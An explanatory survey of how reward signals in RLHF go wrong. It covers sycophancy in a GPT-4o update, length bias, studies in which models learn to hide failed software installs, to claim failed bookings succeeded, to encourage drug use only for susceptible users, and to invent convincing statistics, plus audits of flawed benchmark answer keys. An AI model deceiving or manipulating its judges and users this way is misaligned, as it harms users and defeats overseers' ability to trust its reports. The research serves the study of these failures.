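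OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences, so it had much the same blind spot as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

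OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account attributes the problem to several changes and is presented as an early assessment. Neither reports retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

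OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small changes. It said it would change how it uses feedback in training to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

A model's memory of its user may continue to make sycophancy worse. OpenAI said it had seen this in some cases, but had no evidence that it happened in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user directly before their question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profile is added when the model is in use, so better labels alone might not prevent this effect.

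### Correcting a shared bias

Developers can try to remove a known bias from the labels. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers became shorter than the starting model's and AI judges preferred them to ordinary RLHF's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Penalising length during reinforcement learning was even less successful, because in two of the three settings training did not raise the reward at all.

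People sometimes want a longer reply, and correcting for length can remove that preference along with the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2025 work on two length corrections, including balancing. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers favoured the longer reply. The same paper argues that correcting one bias can shift training pressure onto others. If a reward model treats length, confidence and agreement as signs of quality, correcting for length still leaves a language model able to earn reward by sounding confident or agreeing with the user.

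Fein and colleagues corrected reward models after training instead of correcting the labels. They ran each reward model on short and long versions of the same correct answers, and took the average difference in its internal activity as a direction that represents length. They then removed that direction from the activity before the last layer computed the score. When they used the corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the correction had little effect on accuracy in either test. A similar correction for agreement with the user failed because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

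Written criteria can make labellers give more weight to the errors they notice, but don't necessarily help them notice more. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who had checked an output for a list of errors gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely. But the crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors in assertive text worked from the same kind of list.

The criteria given to an AI judge can reduce a bias or add to it. Sharma and colleagues added a written request for truthful answers to the text that Claude 2's reward model read, and its picks became less sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the opposite effect when they trained a small model using judges whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that played those values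 down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

A developer can also train an ensemble, which is several reward models fitted separately to the same labels, and use their average or lowest score. Separately trained models tend to make different guesses about unfamiliar text, so a reply that exploits one model's mistake will often score badly with another. This helps against overoptimisation but does little about a shared bias, because if every model has learned to add 0.8 for length, their average will include that 0.8 too. Fein and colleagues also point out that ensembles can't single out and remove a particular misleading feature.

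Collecting fresh labels during training has a similar limit. As the language model changes, labellers compare its latest replies, and the developer refits the reward model with their choices included. The reward model then extrapolates less when it scores the language model's current text, which helps as long as labellers can recognise what is wrong with the new replies. Sharma and colleagues collected choices from five crowdworkers for each misconception in their study, partly to find out whether more human feedback would fix the reward model. People chose the correction less reliably on the harder misconceptions, even by majority vote, so fresh labels from the same people would have taught the reward model some of the same mistakes.

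## Does training on approval teach models to mislead their judges?

Labellers already prefer long, confident or flattering replies before training starts, and a model can earn reward by matching that preference. A model can also earn reward by misleading labellers about what it has done, because they approve of outputs that look right to them, including those whose faults are hard to see.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example, a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues in which an AI system had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People judged videos of its attempts. When the hand was merely in front of the ball, they sometimes believed it was grasping the ball and gave positive feedback. Training reinforces whatever earns approval, so it reinforced putting the hand in front of the ball, even though nobody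 had designed this illusion.

Some arithmetic shows when this is likely to happen. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and labellers accept a share a of its right outputs and a share f of its wrong ones (the false positive rate). The approval rate is then

p × a + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time, and labellers approve 90% of its correct outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is 65%. That rate rises to 70% if the model is right 10 percentage points more often, and also if labellers approve 10 points more of its wrong outputs. Training doesn't distinguish between the two. If labellers already approve 70% of wrong outputs, being right 10 points more often adds only 2 points of approval, while a 10-point increase in the share of wrong outputs approved still adds 5. And if the task is beyond the model, so that it can't be right more often, approval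 can rise only if its outputs become more convincing.

### When labellers see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does when labellers see only part of an AI system's work. This is a realistic worry for systems that browse the web or run software, since much of what they do is hidden from the user.

In their model, each run of the system has a true value to the labeller, G. The labeller sees only a record of the run and judges it by G_obs, the average value of the runs that could have produced that record, weighted by how likely each one seems. Otherwise, the labeller fits the noisy-rational model. Ordinary RLHF assumes that labellers saw everything, so even with unlimited data it learns G_obs instead of G. It then trains the system to produce records that look good.

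The labeller can be wrong in two directions:

- overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that RLHF selects with the truly best behaviour. The selected behaviour shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best behaviour and looks better to the labeller. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true value. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

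Their main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The whole run is worth 11 if CUDA installs and −4 if the installation visibly fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, which makes a failed run worth −5 because the labeller dislikes hidden failures. A successful installation appears in the log either way.

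Suppose half of all attempts succeed. When an attempt fails with its errors suppressed, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the agent had stopped after the driver. If the labeller thinks these two explanations are equally likely, they value that log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2, higher than the −4 they would give a visible failure.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | Average value to the labeller |
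|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best behaviour is to try CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF selects behaviour that hides them. This is deceptive inflation because the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5 and the agent's work looks better than before.

Labellers would have to be much more suspicious to prevent this. If a labeller gives a probability q to a hidden failure, they value the silent log at 1 − 6q, which falls below −4 only when q is above 83%. A labeller who is 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure would still train the agent to hide its failures.

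A labeller's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose only 10% of attempts to install CUDA succeed, so the agent should stop after installing the driver, but the labeller is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the labeller values it at −4.4. The labeller correctly values trying CUDA and showing errors at −2.5, and values trying it and hiding errors at −2.9. RLHF therefore favours trying CUDA and showing errors, even though the attempt will probably fail, because a visible failure at least rules out a hidden one. This overjustification reduces the average underestimation error from 5.4 to 0, but makes the agent's work worth 3.5 less.

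RLHF would not train the model to stop in this case, however suspicious the judge is. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, and a success looks far better, so trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better on average than stopping.

Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general, assuming that the same events always produce the same record. If RLHF selects a behaviour that is not truly the best, and would not select the best one, the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation error minus average underestimation error. Moving from the best behaviour to the selected one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference between the two errors must grow, which means that overestimation error rises (deceptive inflation), underestimation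 error falls (overjustification), or both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

The labeller in this model doesn't know how the agent tends to behave. If they knew exactly and reasoned perfectly, their average judgement of the agent would be correct. In the first version of the example, a labeller who knew that the agent always tried CUDA with errors hidden would read every silent log as a failure and value it at −5. Lang and colleagues reasonably call such a labeller unrealistic, but real labellers might partly learn the agent's habits if they kept catching the same trick.

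### Modelling what the labeller believes

A developer who knew what labellers believed when they judged each record could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases, two based on the CUDA example and two on a similar one. Ordinary RLHF selected the wrong behaviour in all four. A version given the labeller's exact beliefs selected the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

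The failure was the case in the table above, and no amount of data can rule it out. A successful installation looks the same to the labeller whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the labels reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. Suppose the labeller thinks the two are equally likely. Their choices would be the same if both were worth 11, or if success with errors suppressed were worth 21 and ordinary success were worth 1. A reward model that learned the second set of values would train the agent to suppress errors, even though it modelled the labeller's beliefs perfectly.

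Lang and colleagues prove that when the labels do leave only one explanation, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values, so the correction doesn't need perfect information.

Nobody could write down a labeller's beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a real task. Lang and Forré therefore propose modelling beliefs about a limited number of features, such as whether the hand is grasping the ball:

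- true value of a run = sum over features of (how strongly the feature is present × its worth)
- labeller's feedback = sum over features of (how strongly the labeller believes it is present × its worth)

Suppose the labeller gives the misleading clip a 10. A developer who knew that the labeller thought the clip showed a grasp could assign the 10 to grasping, which is what the labeller wanted to reward. The clip contains no grasp, so its corrected value is 0.

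To do this, the developer needs to know which features matter to the labeller, how strongly each is present in a run, and how strongly the labeller believes it is present. The labeller's beliefs also have to vary enough to reveal how much the labeller values each feature. Labellers don't have to notice a certain kind of fault every time, but if they never notice it, the developer can't learn from their feedback how bad they would consider it.

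Since no one has a list of the features in a labeller's head, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model instead. They assume that a simple linear formula can extract human concepts from this activity. One version of the model would read the full record of a run, and another would stand in for the labeller. The developer would use the labellers' feedback to fit a reward formula to the stand-in's activity, then apply the same formula to the activity of the version that read the full record.

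If labellers lack information, the stand-in can be the same model, given only what they saw. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is trained only on what the labeller could see. If labellers see everything but misunderstand it, the stand-in must make the same mistakes. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they have not tested any of it. A prompt might change what a model writes without changing its internal activity in the right way. A weaker model might also make different mistakes from a person.

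A developer could avoid modelling beliefs by paying some labellers to examine the full record and combining their labels with cheaper ones. But this only helps when a person who has the full record can judge what the model did.

### Wen and colleagues' test with human judges

In theory, training on approval can reward misleading outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training produces outputs that mislead real people.

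They used two tasks whose answers they could check. The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers. The programming task came from APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

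Wen and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained each on demonstrations, then applied RLHF. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages, and the other on the votes of Chatbot Arena users.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63). The verdicts correlated less closely with correctness, measured by whether a program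 passed all the tests (0.49).

The researchers then recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten university students with Python experience judged the programs. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

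| | Reading, reward model for this task | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after RLHF | 71% | 76% | 90% |

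Approval rose in all three set-ups, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The false positive rate rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

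Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is less certain than the reading ones because it comes from ten people. If RLHF had no effect on evaluators' errors, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for each reading set-up.

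The outputs and the evaluators' comments suggest how RLHF made mistakes harder to catch. Before RLHF, the model might start an argument for a wrong answer by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one example, the model supported a wrong answer about the funding of academic journals with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

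Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore relied on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the program it replaced had passed 58.3%. The earlier program was closer to correct but easier to reject because its error was easy to see.

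Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward, instead of a stand-in for human judgement. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused models to mislead evaluators.

They also tested a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs that something is wrong. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. On the models trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than chance. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading outputs that arise as a side effect of training.

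### What the re-examination found

Wen and colleagues described their set-up as ordinary RLHF, with nothing designed to encourage misleading outputs. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who had planned to build on the experiment, disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

The three researchers became suspicious when their reproduction answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues had released also gave mostly one letter, answering B in 88.5% of cases. The model might not have been reading for the answer because the code cut each passage off after about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information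 to answer the question.

The reward models had even less information. Their input included the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. They could score an argument on whether it resembled the kind people accept, but not on whether it was true. In the approval formula, the language model could hardly raise p and the reward model could hardly detect a rise in p, so training could reward almost nothing except more convincing arguments.

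The researchers then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving both models the full passage. To fit the passage in, they switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. They found no overoptimisation, which they call reward hacking and define as reward rising while accuracy falls.

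In one of their own checks, they kept the new model and prompting but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but there was still no overoptimisation. The missing text therefore explains why the original model couldn't improve, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell, which must also depend on the older model or the prompting. This doesn't fit the claim in the ICLR Blogposts article that the missing text was entirely responsible. A run in which reward rises while accuracy stays at chance doesn't count as overoptimisation, but it looks a lot like what Wen and colleagues reported, which was higher approval without more correct answers.

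The re-examination covers only one of the three set-ups in full. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and the researchers had a small academic budget. For programming, they found milder versions of the same problem but didn't retrain the model. The training code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions (their summary gives 35%) and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs.

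The re-examination also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes mistakes, and these could be more or less convincing than those it made before RLHF. Nobody has measured this, so the re-examination shows that approval and accuracy can rise together, but not that the remaining errors are easy to catch.

According to the article, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluation is similarly limited. The first author added that human judges in earlier research on the same passages hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll answered that those judges had information sources that the reward models lacked, and that the original paper never mentioned these restrictions.

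The reply is reasonable for the reward model. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so a labeller in a hurry may judge an argument mostly by how it sounds, and a reward model that can't see the passage crudely imitates that labeller. The reply is much less convincing for the language model, because developers have no good reason to ask a model about text it can't see, and most would treat doing so as a bug.

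The original experiment therefore shows that training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing when the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't detect the error. The effect carried over from the reward model to people, who accepted far more of the wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading by default. Cut-off text probably matters less to the programming result, since most problem descriptions were complete, but that result is based on only ten evaluators.

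### Training on feedback from users

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training models on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but question how much ordinary training on paid labellers' judgements leads models to do so. They think training on feedback from users is different. In an earlier study of user feedback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

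The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to be safe, and alternated between collecting ratings and training on them. Other language models played the users. In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see.

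Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use when users wanted it to. When a booking failed, it often told users that the booking had succeeded, because they gave it lower ratings when it mentioned the error. This is almost the same form of deceptive inflation as the hidden CUDA failure. The same training also made Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters more harmful.

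Most real people would not approve of a therapist encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users susceptible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in conversations with them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation included background on the user, which described some as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The effect didn't depend on those particular descriptions.

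A rare group can have this much influence because other users never see how the chatbot treats it. Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of harmful advice, with a thumbs-up worth 1 and a thumbs-down worth −1. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96, and giving everyone harmful advice earns −0.96. Giving each group the advice it likes earns 1. That is only 0.04 more than good advice for everyone earns, but no user gives a thumbs-down.

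Feedback from users may be riskier than feedback from paid labellers, partly because a model can have more information about the person judging it. It usually has none about a labeller, so training can only favour tricks that work on labellers in general. But a user's messages, and any stored memory of earlier conversations, can reveal what will work on that user. Labellers who chat with the model themselves before rating it are less protected, because their messages can reveal this too.

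These results show how training responds to flawed feedback, but they don't measure how common such feedback is. The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them approve of harmful replies. In another set of conversations, users had a good experience after following harmful advice, an outcome Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They argue that the targeting result makes this less of a problem because it requires only a small minority of users to behave this way. The April 2025 GPT-4o update later gave some real-world support to the broader concern about user ratings, although OpenAI reported general flattery, not targeting.

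Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. They first mixed in standard safety data, which did little to stop the harmful therapy advice even when it made up 75% of the training examples. They then had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to discouraging users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful.

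The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable sign of harmful advice either. When the researchers let it reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They had not trained it on any such reasoning. They caution that this text may not reflect how the model arrived at its replies.

Standard tests also missed much of the harm. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the harmful therapy advice largely in place. An AI judge that read conversations like those used in training could recognise openly harmful replies but often missed subtler ones. Only the developer is likely to have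 such conversations, so an outside tester using general prompts might never produce the cues that trigger the behaviour.

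## Can people judge work that exceeds their own ability?

Wen and colleagues' model misled readers who had three minutes per answer. Other people, working without a time limit, had already determined which answers were right, so people could identify the errors given enough time. As models improve, developers will increasingly want labels on work that the labeller could not have produced, and more time may not be enough to judge it.

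### Producing, recognising and finding flaws

Judging work takes two abilities that are distinct from the ability to produce it: recognising that a correct answer is correct, and finding the flaw in a wrong answer that looks plausible. People can have one without the other. A reviewer who accepts every answer, for example, is right about all the correct ones but never finds a flaw.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of a model's correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones, however good the model is.

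| Model's accuracy | Accepted outputs that are correct | Rejected outputs that are wrong | Reviewer's verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 88% | 80% |
| 80% | 92% | 64% | 86% |
| 95% | 98% | 27% | 89% |

When the model is right 95% of the time, the reviewer makes more mistakes than the model, and nearly three quarters of the outputs the reviewer rejects are correct. Once the model's accuracy passes 87.5%, a developer would be right more often by assuming every output is correct than by believing the reviewer.

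The reviewer is still useful because accepted outputs are correct 98% of the time, compared with 95% for all outputs. Training on the verdicts would therefore still favour correct work on average. A person can supervise a model that is better than they are, as long as they accept its correct outputs more often than its wrong ones. This gap may shrink as training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, because the remaining mistakes are disproportionately ones they miss.

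### When checking is easier than producing

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trial division means trying 23 primes that don't work before reaching 89, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. Checking is easier here because the solver searches through many candidates while the checker looks at one, and because the answer comes with everything needed to test it. The same is true of a completed crossword or a route that is supposed to be under ten miles long.

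This advantage shrinks when an answer has to be right in every case. For example, a program that must never lose a customer's data has to keep it safe on every possible input. A reviewer can prove the program wrong by finding one failure, but passing tests show only that it works on the inputs tested. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time. The reviewer could read the code instead, but they would have to keep track of how distant parts of it affect each other, which in a long program can be as hard as writing it.

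Proofs pose a similar problem, because a single wrong step invalidates a proof and may look like all the others. To find that step, a reviewer has to know the fact it violates. If a theorem holds only for finite groups and the reviewer has forgotten this, they will accept a proof that applies it to an infinite group, and they might make the same mistake in a proof of their own.

Advice can be the hardest kind of work to check. A person who asks for a retirement plan will find out in thirty years whether it worked, and even then won't know how much was luck. A labeller rating the plan today can only judge its reasoning and tone.

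### Errors in expert-written answers

It is hard to measure how often experts fail at the limit of their knowledge, because doing so requires answers more reliable than theirs. The answer keys of difficult benchmarks give some idea. Experts choose the questions, write the answers and check each other's work, so these gold labels are made under better conditions than most training data, but several audits have found that many are wrong.

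*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a set of unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem by then, but second reviews of a random subsample found errors needing correction in about one problem in 20.

An AI-assisted review later contradicted that estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12. Errors were slightly less common in the research-level problems (19 of 50) than in the easier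 ones (128 of 300), so difficulty alone doesn't explain them.

The 42% includes both wrong answers and smaller faults, such as a missing assumption, and the changelog doesn't separate them. The benchmark also grew after the early estimate. Still, the large difference between 5% and 42% suggests that a second expert reading a problem misses much of what the first one missed.

### Humanity's Last Exam

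*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the same name, with 2,500 questions across dozens of academic subjects. Subject experts wrote the questions, and the organisers rejected any that leading models could answer. Reviewers with graduate-level training then gave feedback, and organisers and experts approved the final set. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

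FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. One of its agents and independent experts compared each official answer with published research (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. A contradicted answer isn't always wrong, since papers can be wrong.

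The exam's organisers then ran their own check and found an error rate of 18% in a health-focused subset, or 25% by another way of counting, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post about the audit. Neither these figures nor FutureHouse's apply to the whole exam, in which mathematics is the largest subject.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted it eight times, and experts at Alibaba made the final decision. They passed 668 questions without changes. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to flawed questions, and 1,143 went into the revised set after further checks. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved because the reviewers lacked the evidence or specialist knowledge to settle them.

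A revised question did not necessarily have a wrong answer, since the defects included ambiguous wording and bad notation. The change in scores is a better guide to how many errors mattered. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose statement or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions barely changed, the questions with wrong statements or answers make up roughly a quarter of the set. This evidence is partly circular, because AI models helped to find the errors. If their attempts swayed the experts, some corrections may have brought the answer key closer to the answers models tend to give.

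The 689 unresolved questions are probably the most relevant to supervision. People wrote an answer to each one, but other qualified people with help from models could not establish whether it was right.

### Why the hardest cases have the worst labels

Removing the questions that models could answer also made errors more common. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get 100 of the answers wrong. A model answers 80% of the 900 sound questions correctly and never matches the experts' answers on the 100 faulty ones. If the organisers drop every question on which the model and the experts agree, they keep 180 sound questions and all 100 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 10% to 36%. If the model answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, only 45 of those remain and the error rate is 69%.

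When a weak model's answer differs from a training label, the model is usually wrong, but with a strong model it is quite likely that the label is wrong. A developer who collects the cases a strong model appears to fail, in order to train on them more heavily, may therefore be collecting the labellers' mistakes.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from a subset of this kind. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real fault or request in an open-source project. A model reads the description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. The tests serve as a human label, although people wrote them for a different purpose. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks in 2024 to filter out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

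OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

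In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered things the description left out. One description mentions a single fault, but the original programmer had fixed three, and the tests check all three.

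The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The rate for the whole benchmark would be 16% only if the other 362 tasks were sound. Selecting tasks that a model fails helps find tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lenient because they let faulty code pass.

A faulty label can also reward the wrong ability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Training on a task like this would teach the model to remember the project's history, which wouldn't help it with a new program.

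OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The paper estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken (34.1%).

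These percentages are minimums for the whole set, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who audited all the tasks, puts the share that cannot be solved fairly at 15 to 24%. OpenAI's figures also include tasks whose tests are too lenient. Without those tasks, they drop to about 23 to 25%, which is closer to the post's estimate.

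The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the models passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total, either because the tests are lenient or because the models guessed or had memorized what the tests check for.

### What the audits measure

These error rates reflect limited effort as well as limited ability. Reviewers of *Humanity's Last Exam* had minutes per question, and nobody designed the tests in SWE-bench to grade strangers' code. People also seem much better at confirming an error than at finding one. On SWE-bench Pro, "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task. (They formed their own view first, but could then read the automatic analysis, so this agreement isn't fully independent.)

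However, an audit counts only the errors that someone or something notices. If the experts and the AI models share a misconception, the wrong answer stays in the key and counts as verified. The audits also cover only questions with short answers or tests, where it is clear what counts as wrong. An expert's rating of a long policy analysis might contain as many mistakes, but no one could audit it in this way.

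### Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs

More direct evidence comes from experts who judge what models write. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used ten research problems from mathematicians who had each proved their result in at most eight pages but not published it. The researchers gave the problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three systems that academic teams had built on public models, and received 39 solutions.

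Thirty mathematicians, all specialists in the relevant fields, refereed the solutions over two days at Harvard. Two or three of them graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. They used four grades: "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject". Referees counted a gap as minor if they judged that a competent colleague could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the fix.

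On seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed with no more than minor revisions. On two others, the best solution needed major revisions, and on the last no system made substantial progress. One system solved a problem about random processes with a kind of proof that the people who first solved it hadn't found. The referees were impressed and recognised that the proof was correct, which is good evidence that people can recognise more than they can produce.

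Referees repeatedly found that the failed solutions covered the routine steps in meticulous detail and the hardest ones hastily. Some justified a key step by appealing to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. A less expert reader would probably check the steps they could follow, find them all correct, and trust the rest, so the careful parts would make the gap harder to catch.

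Abouzaid and colleagues did not measure how often the referees were wrong, and probably could not have, since the referees were the best judges available. People had also already solved every problem. The exercise therefore shows that specialists who have time can judge AI work at about their own level, but it provides little evidence about whether they can judge work that no specialist could do.

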